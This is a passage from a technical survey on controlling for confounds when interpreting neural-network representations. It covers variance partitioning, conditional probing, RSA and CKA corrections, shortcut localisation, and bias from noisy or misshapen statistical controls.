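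The scale of the units can greatly change the result. A layer with units *s* + *c* and *s* − *c* contains the same information as one with units *s* and *c*, and its raw activations give the same shares, with 0.18 unique to each attribute and 0.64 shared. But *s* + *c* has nine times the variance of *s* − *c*, so it contributes most of the total variance. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation makes the two count equally, which raises each unique share to 0.5 and reduces the shared variance to zero.

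Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, have a few units with disproportionately large variance. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, divide every unit by its standard deviation so that these few don't dominate the analysis. But the same layer can have a unique share of 0.18 on one scale and 0.5 on another, so a reader needs to know whether the analyst rescaled the units.

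Five attributes would divide the explained variance into 31 parts, so analysts usually report only each attribute's unique share and sometimes the loss in explained variance from deleting two attributes together. If this joint loss exceeds the sum of the two separate losses, the excess is variance that either of the two could explain but none of the others could.

### What speech and text models encode

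Shen and colleagues applied the encoding route to BERT, a text model, and to three versions of wav2vec2: the base version, one fine-tuned for speech recognition and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. They used five blocks of attributes:

- Acoustics: 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness, taken every 20 milliseconds.
- Phonetics: the probability of each speech sound at that moment.
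- Speaker: one indicator for each speaker.
- Syntax: the word's grammatical category and role, its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, its position, and the depth and length of the whole sentence.
- Lexicon: a list of 100 numbers for each word from fastText, a system that gives a word the same numbers in every sentence.

The data came from 100 hours of recorded audiobooks. The study sampled about 230,000 moments of speech for the speech models and about 180,000 words or word pieces for BERT. The regressions were fitted on 80% of these samples and tested on the rest, and the ridge penalty was chosen again after each deletion.

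They also fitted ordinary decoding probes to wav2vec2-base. At the best layer for each attribute, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy (layer 12) and the speech sound with 70.3% (layer 9). The encoding results suggest that the model's representations are not mostly about who is speaking, despite the higher accuracy for speakers, because deleting either phonetics or acoustics reduced explained variance more than deleting the speaker did at every layer.

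The two results are compatible because a probe can reach high accuracy by using directions in which speakers differ consistently, even if those directions account for little of the layer's variance. The two accuracies are also hard to compare because one task has hundreds of possible speakers and the other has a few dozen possible sounds.

The gap is clearer in the fine-tuned models. In the top four layers of the speaker-identification model, all the attributes together explained most of the variance, but without the speaker they explained almost none. Yet a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers well above the baseline. In the speech-recognition model, a probe could still identify speakers from the top layers, although removing the speaker barely reduced the explained variance. The speaker result did not hold for another speaker-identification model, which was fine-tuned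 on different recordings and looked much like the base version. Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned the first model on the same collection of recordings used in the analysis.

The ranking in wav2vec2-base may understate the speaker's contribution, because the speaker's unique share excludes whatever the acoustic measurements also predict, and pitch helps distinguish one voice from another. Shen and colleagues checked for overlap by predicting the speaker from the acoustic measurements. Their predictions were correct only 6.1% of the time, against a baseline of about 0.4%, and they concluded that these measurements contain almost no information about the speaker.

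But the overlap can be large even when pitch predicts the speaker poorly. Suppose 100 speakers have the same high pitch and another 100 have the same low pitch. You could guess the right speaker from the pitch only 1% of the time. The speaker's identity would still determine the pitch exactly, so all the variance that pitch explains in the activations would be shared with speaker identity.

The syntax experiment addresses whether a network represents grammatical category or only the word. In BERT and both speech models tested, deleting the lexicon caused a larger loss than deleting syntax, but deleting syntax always caused some loss. Both losses were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and fine-tuning for speech recognition increased both. Two other text models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, gave results similar to BERT's.

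This does not establish what grammatical category itself contributes, because the syntax block also contains the word's position and the sentence's length. The fastText vectors predict almost nothing about either (R² of about 0.01), so deleting the block could produce a loss even if category contributed nothing. The vectors are also an incomplete lexical control, since a linear probe recovers a word's category from them only 63% of the time, although most words nearly determine their category. The category labels could therefore get credit for information about the word that the vectors lack. A more direct test would delete only category from a regression with an indicator for each word.

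An attribute's share also depends partly on how richly the analyst describes it. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical block from 100 columns to 25, the size of the acoustic block, it kept only about 57% of its contribution in wav2vec2-base, and with 10 columns it kept about 29%. The larger lexical blocks describe words in more detail, and the number of columns alone does not explain the difference. Shuffling a block's rows, which keeps the columns but breaks their link to the inputs, caused nearly the same loss as deleting the block. The phonetic block was also less predictive when they reduced its probabilities to a single label for each moment. They regard comparisons of one attribute across models as more robust than comparisons between attributes.

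Their regression is also linear, so it can miss what a layer encodes nonlinearly. An attribute may have a large share only because it is easy to learn, as Lampinen and colleagues found with their easy and hard attributes. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) similarly proposes that when models learn facts in several languages, the language of the text takes up more of the representation if it is easy to recognize and helps to predict the answer.

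### Predicting the attribute when the control is already available

The decoding route keeps the attribute as the thing to predict and gives the control to the probe as an extra input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the gain as

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is a list of numbers describing the control, φ(X) is the layer's representation of the input, and Perf is a probe's performance on held-out data. One probe receives B and φ(X), while the other receives B and a list of zeros, which only keeps the inputs the same length. Any improvement of the first probe over the second comes from something the probe can use in φ(X) but not in B.

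Earlier researchers usually compared a probe on the activations alone with a probe on the control alone, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose a 100-word text contains 50 nouns and 50 verbs. Eighty of the words are unambiguous, and the other 20 are words like "drink", used ten times as nouns and ten times as verbs. Suppose also that a layer encodes the category of the 20 ambiguous words and nothing about the others.

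Of the 100 words, 20 are ambiguous. A probe given only the word gets 90 right, because it gets only half of the ambiguous ones right. A probe given only the activations gets all 20 ambiguous words right and half of the other 80, for a total of 60. The older comparison subtracts the first score from the second and gives −30 points, even though the layer does encode information about grammar. A probe given both inputs gets all 100 right, so conditional probing measures the layer's contribution as the 10-point gain over the word alone.

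Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits of uncertainty removed. In this example, knowing only the word leaves one bit of uncertainty when the word is ambiguous, or 0.2 bits per word on average, and the activations remove all of it. Hewitt and colleagues count only information that a given kind of probe can use, which they call V-information. Standard information theory is unsuitable here because it treats an encrypted document as having as much information about its topic as the original, even though no simple probe could extract that information.

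Hewitt and Liang had suggested that ELMo's first layer scores better than its second because words are easier to identify there. Conditional probing was developed to test this explanation, using ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, as the control. In the older comparison, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about grammatical category and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer was still ahead, but by half as much.

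In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its input layer, the older comparison suggested that information about grammatical category fades in the later layers. With conditional probing, only the part already available in the input layer fades, while the part that comes from context persists into much later layers. The control made little difference for named entities or sentiment.

The method removes only what the probe can extract from the control. If a linear probe can identify words more easily from ELMo's first layer than from its input layer, some of the gain will still come from information about the word. Other researchers subtract the control's contribution from the activations before fitting a probe, which has its own errors.

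### How much was left to gain?

A small gain can mean that the activations add little, or that the control left little for them to add. Garg (2026) separates these cases in *How High Is 0.6?* by comparing the gain with the headroom, the most a probe could gain from the full input.

The main test used small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. The network receives each study's estimate and its sampling variance, a measure of the estimate's random error. The true effect also varies between studies by a hidden amount, which the network must infer to weight the studies properly. Garg probed for the studies' total precision and controlled for the reported sampling variances.

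When Garg moved from the kind of data used in training to data in which sampling error dominated, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the new data contained less evidence about the hidden variation. The network recovered about 95% of the headroom in both cases, so the smaller gain doesn't mean the representation got worse.

Garg could compute the headroom exactly for this task because the rules that generated the data were known. For published probes of language models, the maximum score was usually unknown, so Garg assumed it was perfect and estimated how well the text alone predicted each attribute. For example, earlier researchers had decoded users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used counts of short sequences in the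 conversation text reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the activations could improve very little on the text.

These rechecks compare separate scores for the text and the activations, so they have the same weakness as the older comparison. For a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, a linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 0.74, while a simple record of who had placed each disc scored 0.80. The probe's lower score does not show that the activations add nothing to the record, just as the score of 60 did not in the noun and verb example.

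### Does a model's stated confidence just repeat its token probabilities?

A language model can output a statement of confidence in its answer. It also assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) as it generates the answer. The stated confidence might reflect only these probabilities, or it might depend on something else.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied verbal confidence mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. The model rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers. They controlled for six summaries of the token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens.

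They fitted three ridge regressions to predict the stated confidence from the activations, from the six summaries and from both. The arithmetic is the same as in variance partitioning, but here it divides the variance of the stated confidence rather than that of the activations. The six summaries explained 10.0% of that variance on held-out questions. (The minimum alone explained 10.1%, since extra predictors can slightly lower R² on held-out data.) Adding the activations at the line break after the answer to the six summaries explained another 38 percentage points at layer 40, the best layer.

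The 38 points may well be an underestimate. In another of the paper's analyses, activations at that position alone explained about 75% of the variance in confidence, which would leave at least 65 points that the summaries don't explain. The analyses used different ridge penalties, and a poorly chosen penalty can keep a regression from using much of the information in thousands of activations.

So the stated confidence is not just a weighted sum of these six summaries. The regressions do not rule out that it depends on a nonlinear function of the token probabilities, or on something else that correlates with confidence, such as the topic of the question. They also do not show that the model uses the activations at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues could also decode confidence from the next token, where changing the activations had almost no effect on what the model said. Their evidence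 that the model uses the information at the line break is that changing the activations there did change the stated confidence.

### When the two routes disagree

The encoding route measures how much of a layer's variation an attribute accounts for beyond what the control explains. The decoding route measures how much information the layer adds about the attribute when the control is already known. For one unit and one numerical attribute, the squared partial correlation is the gain in R² from adding either one to a regression that predicts the other from the control, divided by the fraction of variance the control left unexplained. In the earlier example with sentence length as the control, the number of clauses adds 0.003 to the R² for the unit, and the unit adds 0.004 to the R² for the number of clauses.

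The encoding route and a probe can give very different results for a layer with many units, because the encoding route adds up the variance in all directions while a probe can use the most informative one. Suppose a layer has 100 units. Ninety-nine depend only on which word the input is, and each has a variance of 1. The last is +0.1 for nouns and −0.1 for verbs. Every word in the dataset appears equally often as a noun and as a verb, so the category can't be predicted from the word alone. Category's unique share of the layer's variance is 0.01%, or 1% if the analyst rescales the units to equal variance. But adding the activations to a probe that already has the word as input raises its accuracy from 50% to 100%.

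The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a layer's only unit equals *s* − *c* and only one picture in 100 breaks the usual pairing of shape and colour, colour's unique share is 0.99. But a probe given the shape already predicts the colour 99% of the time, so adding the activations raises its accuracy by only one percentage point. As a fraction of the headroom, though, the gain is 100% in both examples.

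Something close to the 100-unit example occurs in real language models. Houghton and colleagues examined six models using 78 words, such as "walk", that appeared at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. For each word, they averaged the representations of its noun uses and verb uses separately. They split these averages into a part common to the word, a part common to the category and a remainder specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. Each word counts equally in both categories, so word and category are not confounded in this comparison.

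Across the six models, the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variance between individual uses and the category for 1% to 3%. These ranges include a parallel analysis of nouns as subjects and objects. The combination of the two accounted for 2% to 8%, and the rest depended on the particular context.

For the largest model in each of the two families, they then removed each word's average representation and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. A linear probe on the remainder still distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% accuracy in one model and 94% in the other (chance is 50%). The remainder included traces of the surrounding text, so the probe may have relied partly on clues such as a preceding "the".

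These results also point to a gap in the usual encoding analysis. A regression that includes the word and the category only as separate attributes assumes that being a verb changes every word's representation in the same way. It leaves the effect specific to "walk" as a verb unexplained, although in these models that effect was often larger than the general effect of category.

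## How are confounds controlled when whole representations are compared?

Researchers also ask whether two networks, or a network and a brain, represent the same inputs in similar ways. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the analyst computes how similar the representations of each pair of inputs are in one network, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists. RSA compares pairs of inputs rather than units because a unit in one network has no counterpart in the other, and the layers may differ in size. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a linear decoder reveals only one projection of a representation, while the full matrix of distances between inputs captures the information available in any linear projection, once the noise is equal in all directions.

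Suppose the inputs are four photographs: a dog on grass, a bus on grass, a dog on a road and a bus on a road. They form six pairs.

| Pair | Pixel overlap | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass, bus on grass | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dog on grass, dog on road | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dog on grass, bus on road | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bus on grass, dog on road | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bus on grass, bus on road | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
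| Dog on road, bus on road | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two networks' similarities correlate at 0.92, but pixel overlap between photographs could account for this apparent agreement in how they represent the photographs. The background fills most of each photograph, and pixel overlap correlates at 0.96 with each network's similarities. To control for it, the analyst computes the partial correlation between the two networks' similarities given pixel overlap. Pixel overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so the partial correlation is about zero.

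The networks differ in their residuals. Network A's are +0.1 for two photographs of the same object on different backgrounds and −0.1 when both object and background differ, so its representation depends on the object. Network B's are +0.1 when a road photograph is paired with the dog on grass and −0.1 when it is paired with the bus on grass, whichever object the road photograph shows.

The same method works for text, with word overlap as the control. It can also test for an attribute in a single network if the analyst replaces the second network's list with one that has a 1 for each pair that shares the attribute and a 0 for every other pair.

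Partialling out a similarity matrix removes only the kind of similarity it measures. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that two systems can get high RSA scores even though they classify objects in qualitatively different ways. For example, one system might rely on shape and the other on texture. If images with similar shapes also have similar textures, the two systems' pairwise similarities will correlate, and controlling for pixel overlap may not remove the correlation. They argue that current datasets probably contain such confounds and recommend altering the images to break them.

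### How many observations are there?

The six pairs are not independent, because each photograph appears in three of them. The standard test treats them as independent and gives a p-value of about 0.009 for a correlation of 0.92. A better test shuffles the photographs in one network's matrix, moving each photograph's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation. Of the 24 possible orderings, 8 give a correlation at least as high as the original, so the p-value is 0.33.

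The problem persists in larger datasets. A hundred photographs form 4,950 pairs, and if all of them were treated as independent, a correlation of 0.03 would be significant. To test a partial correlation, the analyst can shuffle one of the residual matrices in the same way, rather than the original matrix, because shuffling the original would also break its link to the control.

### Why two random networks can look alike

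Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA. In its usual linear form, CKA measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their centred activations, then takes the cosine between the two networks' similarity matrices. It equals 1 when one matrix is a constant multiple of the other.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of two image classifiers with random weights. The CKA is high because each unit in such a layer computes a random weighted sum of pixels. Images with similar pixels get similar sums whatever the weights are, so every random layer roughly reproduces the similarity pattern of its inputs.

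Their deconfounded version, dCKA, removes this pattern in four steps:

1. Compute the similarity matrix *K*₀ of the raw inputs and the matrix *K* of each network's representations.
2. Find the multiple of *K*₀ that best fits *K*, and subtract it. The multiplier is the sum of the products of matching entries in *K*₀ and *K*, divided by the sum of the squared entries of *K*₀.
3. The remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which CKA does not allow. Set them to zero and rescale the matrix.
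4. Compute CKA from the two resulting matrices.

The deconfounded version of RSA, dRSA, uses distances between inputs instead of similarities, skips step 3 and finishes with a rank correlation.

Neither version removes the confound completely. After step 2, the remainder has no overlap with *K*₀ (the products of their matching entries sum to zero). Step 3 then deletes a part whose overlap with *K*₀ was negative or zero, which can leave a positive overlap. dRSA avoids this problem, but its regression has no intercept. Because distances are never negative, forcing the line through zero can leave a correlation with the input distances.

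As with CKA and RSA, rotating a representation doesn't change the method's result, because rotation preserves distances and dot products. Multiplying all the representation's activations by the same number doesn't change the result either. Rescaling units separately can still change it, just as it can change an attribute's unique share.

Cui and colleagues compared CKA and dCKA in several ways:

| | CKA | dCKA |
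|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two random networks, first layer | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, first layer | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Related pairs told apart from random pairs (random weights) | 24% | 50% |
| Related pairs told apart from random pairs (shuffled weights) | 41% | 51% |
| Rank correlation with domain similarity, images | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| Rank correlation with domain similarity, text | −0.231 | 0.717 |
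| Rank correlation with similarity in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

With CKA, the random networks came out more similar to each other than a trained network was to its fine-tuned version. dCKA reversed the order. These two comparisons used only 20 images.

The next two rows come from a larger test, which compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on the smaller CIFAR-10. For each of eight blocks of layers, it counted how many of these 50 pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. dCKA detected all 50 in the first four blocks and almost none after that. Its advantage over ordinary CKA depends heavily on how the random networks are made. The preprint by Cui and colleagues reports that ordinary CKA did much better when they shuffled a trained network's weights instead of drawing very large random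 weights.

The transfer-learning experiment compared a multilingual text model with versions fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, using text in the fine-tuning language. English made up the largest part of the original training data, so Russian was expected to change the model more than English did. CKA indicated the opposite, because the Russian test sentences had their own similarity pattern, which both versions of the model reproduced. dCKA largely restored the expected order. However, the result covers only four languages, and the small standard errors (under 0.02) come from repeating the fine-tuning, not from testing more languages. The image result also rests on only four domains.

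The improvement in the last row is too small to matter in practice. Cui and colleagues also expect CKA and dCKA to lead to similar conclusions when all comparisons use one dataset. They warn against the correction in some neuroscience applications, where input similarity may be part of what the researcher wants to measure.

The preprint notes that errors for pairs that share an image might be correlated, but reports that a Durbin-Watson test found no problem. That test compares only neighbouring entries in a list, so it can miss dependence between entries further apart. Correlated errors matter little for estimating the multiplier in step 2.

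*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) later adopted dCKA because of the random-network problem. Jones, Springer and colleagues, in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, found that correlations between features within an image also inflate similarity scores, in addition to input similarity. When they altered images to isolate the features each network used, networks with different architectures were much less similar than commonly thought.

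Similarity scores can also be too low. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the part of a representation irrelevant to the task can dominate RSA and make networks that do the same thing appear arbitrarily different. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that in deep linear networks, RSA reliably reflects function only when constraints on the representation allow just one similarity matrix. Lampinen and colleagues warn that RSA can mislead when some attributes drive a representation more than others, as the easy attributes did in their networks. Removing input similarity solves none of these problems.

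### Detecting relationships that are not straight lines

Distance correlation compares two representations using the distances between pairs of inputs, and it can detect relationships of any shape. In each representation, the analyst computes the distance between every pair of inputs. The analyst then centres each distance matrix by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the overall average. The squared distance correlation is the average product of matching entries in the two centred matrices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the population, it is zero only if the two representations are independent.

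The unit in the earlier example is active for glowing and scathing reviews but not for lukewarm ones. If the three kinds are equally common and coded 1, −1 and 0, the unit's ordinary correlation with sentiment is zero, but its distance correlation is 0.56.

Zhen, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, used the partial version to measure what one network represents beyond another. It treats each centred distance matrix as a long list and subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the control's matrix, much as dRSA does. (The centring differs slightly, to make the estimate unbiased.)

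Partial distance correlation can detect nonlinear relationships, but its control is linear in the distances because the method subtracts only a multiple of the control's distances. A value of zero therefore does not guarantee conditional independence, and the two representations may still depend on the control in ways the subtraction does not remove.

Zhen and colleagues measured how closely the final representations of networks trained on ImageNet matched the meanings of the class names. They used BERT vectors for the meanings, in which "cat" should be closer to "dog" than to "airplane". A vision transformer scored 0.043 and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 0.036. The transformer still scored 0.028 after they removed what ResNet-50 represented, and ResNet-50 scored 0.017 after they removed what the transformer represented. Each network therefore seems to carry some information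 about the class names that the other lacks, and the transformer carries more of it.

These scores are small, and Zhen and colleagues report no confidence intervals for them. The transformer's own score should not depend on which network it is compared with, yet it varied between 0.042 and 0.044, so differences of 0.002 mean little. The difference between 0.028 and 0.017 is much larger than that.

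The score also measures something other than classification ability. ResNet-152 classified more images correctly than ResNet-50 (82.5% against 79.0%) but had a lower score (0.021 against 0.037). Removing ResNet-50's representation reduced ResNet-152's score to 0.003, while removing ResNet-152's representation reduced ResNet-50's score to 0.030.

### Comparing the image regions that two models rely on

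A network trained to recognise blond hair might use a person's gender as a shortcut if most of the blond people in its training data are women. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR to detect such shortcuts. It compares three models:

- the test model, trained for the task on data that may be biased
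- the attribute model, trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as gender
- the baseline model, trained for the task on data that are roughly balanced for the attribute.

For each image, an attribution method estimates how much each part contributed to a model's prediction. OSCAR divides the image into regions, ranks them by importance and takes each region's median rank across the test images, which gives one list of ranks per model. It then computes the partial correlation between the test model's list and the attribute model's list, controlling for the baseline model's list. This correlation indicates whether the test and attribute models rely on the same regions beyond what the ordinary demands of the task explain.

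Achara and colleagues tested hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. They divided the images in several ways.

| Dataset | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans | 0.89 | not tested |

These values, from 0.76 to 0.97, come from extremely biased training data. The test model for faces was trained on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who were not blond, and only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. Hair colour predicted gender in 99.5% of these images, so the test model was almost a second gender classifier. The X-ray data had the same imbalance. A high correlation between two models trained on nearly the same labels is a useful check on OSCAR, but a failure here would have been stronger evidence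 against the method than this success is for it.

The researchers made the training data less biased by raising the share of exceptions in steps from 0.5% to 40%. As they did, the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces, while accuracy on the worst-served group rose. A linear probe could not show whether a model relied on the attribute as a shortcut. In the ResNet50 face models, gender was almost equally decodable either way, with a probe AUC of 0.982 for the most biased data and 0.972 for the balanced data.

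The number of regions overstates the amount of evidence, just as the number of pairs does in RSA. For a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 gives a 7 × 7 grid of values, which Achara and colleagues enlarge to the full image and divide into 784 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. These 784 regions therefore come from only 49 values, and neighbouring values are usually similar. The permutation test shuffles the regions separately, so its p-values are too small, as with Billa's shuffled layers. The highest correlations would probably still be significant under a stricter test, but a correlation of 0.76 would be barely significant at the 5% level with eight independent regions. Achara and colleagues also resampled the test images to get confidence intervals, but this measures uncertainty about the images, not about the regions.

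As with any partial correlation, a value of 0.96 does not mean that gender accounts for most of the test model's ranking. Agreement about regions also does not prove that two models use the same information, since one could use the skin texture of a cheek and the other its shape. The baseline is an imperfect control as well. For faces, its training data contained 2,500 blond women but only 1,374 blond men, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned some of the shortcut itself.

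Achara and colleagues therefore tested the regions by weakening those that OSCAR linked to the attribute, strengthening those it linked to the task, and measuring accuracy on the combination of label and gender where the model did worst. For the ResNet50 face model, this accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. Moving the same weights to the wrong places left it at 21% on average, so the location of the regions mattered. For X-rays, where the partial correlation was also about 0.9, the same intervention raised this accuracy only from 26% to 30% in ResNet50 and slightly lowered it in InceptionV3. They suggest that the intervention worked less well on X-rays because fluid can appear in different places in different images, which makes a single map of regions less useful.

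## When does a control leave confounding behind?

Controlling for a variable removes only the confounding that a regression can capture using that variable's recorded values. Some confounding remains if those values contain errors, if the regression assumes the wrong shape for the relationship, or if the confounder is missing from the regression. An attribute can then stay correlated with a unit that does not represent it.

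### A control measured with error

Suppose a unit in a language model responds to how formal a text is. Formality correlates at 0.8 with the unit's activation and at 0.7 with average word length, and activation and word length have no other link. Activation and word length will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Controlling for formality would correctly reduce this correlation to zero if the analyst knew exactly how formal each text was.

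In practice the analyst has ratings of formality, which contain errors. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true formality rather than random error. Psychologists usually accept a reliability of about 0.8.

Random error weakens every correlation with the ratings by a factor of √0.8, or about 0.894. The ratings therefore correlate at 0.716 with the unit and at 0.626 with word length. The correlation between the unit and word length stays at 0.56, because it doesn't involve the ratings. The usual formula now gives

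(0.56 − 0.716 × 0.626) / √[(1 − 0.716²) × (1 − 0.626²)] = 0.112 / 0.545 ≈ 0.21

The control has removed most of the false correlation, but not all of it. In general, if *r*(U,C) and *r*(A,C) are the true confounder's correlations with the unit and the attribute, and *q* is the reliability of its measurement, what remains is

*r*(U,C) × *r*(A,C) × (1 − *q*) / √{[1 − *q* × *r*(U,C)²] × [1 − *q* × *r*(A,C)²]}

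| Reliability of the ratings | Partial correlation between unit and word length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.56 |

Kahneman (1965), in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable*, called this bias under-correction and noted that it also affects matched groups and analysis of covariance. Meehl (1970), in *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design*, complained that many researchers had failed to recognise it.

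More data makes the problem worse, at least for anyone who relies on significance tests. The correct partial correlation is zero, but a larger sample tends to bring the estimate closer to 0.21. With 100 texts, a partial correlation of 0.21 gives a *t* of about 2.1, and roughly half of all samples of that size would produce a significant result. With 1,000 texts, *t* is about 6.6, and with 10,000 it is about 21.

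Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and drownings. People buy more ice cream on hot days, when more people also drown in swimming pools. In a simulated summer of 120 days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a false correlation between ice cream and drowning 92% of the time.

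They also calculated how often a test at the 5% level would give a false positive in more typical studies. Suppose the confounder correlates at only 0.2 with both the predictor and the outcome, and accounts for all of the association between them. With 30,000 observations, a modest number of tokens for a language model study, the test gives a false positive 25% of the time when reliability is 0.8 and 76% of the time when it is 0.4.

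In their calculations, false positives become rare again when reliability is close to zero, because they assume that the predictor is measured as badly as the control, so the test cannot detect anything. Someone studying a network cannot rely on this. If word length is exact and only the formality ratings are noisy, the false correlation keeps growing as the ratings get worse, as in the table above.

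Errors in the attribute's labels are less dangerous than errors in the control. If the control is exact, random labeling errors weaken a real link but don't create a false one. The activations are rarely a source of error, because a network normally computes the same activations for the same input. Some controls are also exact, such as sentence length, layer number and word identity. But replacing word identity with vectors that capture it only partly, as Shen and colleagues did with fastText, leaves some confounding behind.

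Measurement noise can also make one attribute look like two. Suppose an analyst's ratings of formality and politeness both measure a single attribute that the unit tracks. Each set of ratings then helps correct the errors in the other, so each explains some of the unit's variance that the other doesn't. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that if both measures have a reliability of 0.8 and the underlying attribute correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, 300 observations are enough for both to be significant more than 65% of the time. The analyst could easily conclude that the network represents formality and politeness separately.

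### Correcting for a noisy control

Kahneman noted that analysts can correct the bias in a partial correlation if they know the control's reliability. They divide each correlation with the control by the square root of that reliability before using the formula. In our example this turns 0.716 and 0.626 back into 0.8 and 0.7, and the partial correlation becomes zero.

However, the result depends heavily on the reliability the analyst assumes. If the true reliability is 0.8 and the analyst assumes 0.9, the corrected partial correlation is still 0.13. If the analyst assumes 0.7, it is −0.23, a false correlation as large as the original one in the opposite direction. When there is only one measurement of each variable, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities and seeing where the conclusion changes.

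When there are several measurements of the same attribute, structural equation modelling can estimate their reliability from the data. It treats the true attribute as an unobserved variable, which each measurement reflects with some error, and estimates the relationships between the unobserved variables directly. Westfall and Yarkoni tried it on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they engaged in 60 kinds of behaviour. Both questionnaires have scales for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, which psychologists think measure the same three traits. In ordinary regressions, the two scores for each trait often appeared to predict behaviour independently of each other, but in the structural models they almost never did.

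### Labels from classifiers and language models

Nobody has an exact record of how formal or positive a text is, so researchers often use labels from a classifier or a language model. Controlling for these labels can leave some confounding behind, even if they are right 95% of the time.

If half the inputs have the attribute and mistakes are equally common in both directions, labels that are 95% accurate correlate with the truth at 0.9. The square of this correlation, 0.81, replaces the reliability in the formula above. With the same correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, controlling for these labels would leave a partial correlation of about 0.20. Controlling for labels that are 90% accurate would leave 0.32.

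The same labelling accuracy leaves more confounding behind when the attribute is rare. Suppose only 5% of the inputs have the attribute, and the labeller is right 95% of the time whether or not an input has it. Half of its positive labels are then wrong, the reliability is about 0.45, and the partial correlation would be 0.41. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to judge a control, and a paper that uses automatic labels should also report how common the attribute is.

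These figures assume that the labeller's mistakes are random once we know the true label, but a language model's mistakes may well not be. The model might call a text formal because the words are long, and its labels would then contain information about word length that is unrelated to formality. Controlling for such labels can remove too much and push the partial correlation below zero. The same can happen if the unit also reflects the labeller's mistakes, which is quite possible when the labeller and the model being studied learned from similar text. The correction for reliability doesn't work in either case.

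The most useful check is to have people carefully label a random sample of the inputs. The analyst can then estimate how often the automatic labels are wrong in each direction, and whether the mistakes correlate with the unit or the attribute. Averaging several labels also helps if their mistakes are independent. Three independent sets of ratings, each with a reliability of 0.8, have a combined reliability of 0.92, which would reduce the false correlation in our example from 0.21 to 0.09. Asking the same language model three times would help less, because it would repeat many of its mistakes.

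### A control with the wrong shape

A perfectly measured control can also leave confounding behind if its effect is curved and the regression fits a straight line.

Suppose a token's position in a text runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, with every position equally common. A unit's activation and an attribute, such as how often the text repeats itself, both increase with the square of position. Each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they are otherwise unrelated. Their ordinary correlation is 0.90. A straight line captures 94% of the variance in the squared position, yet the partial correlation after a linear control for position is still 0.36. Adding the square of position to the regression reduces the partial correlation to zero.

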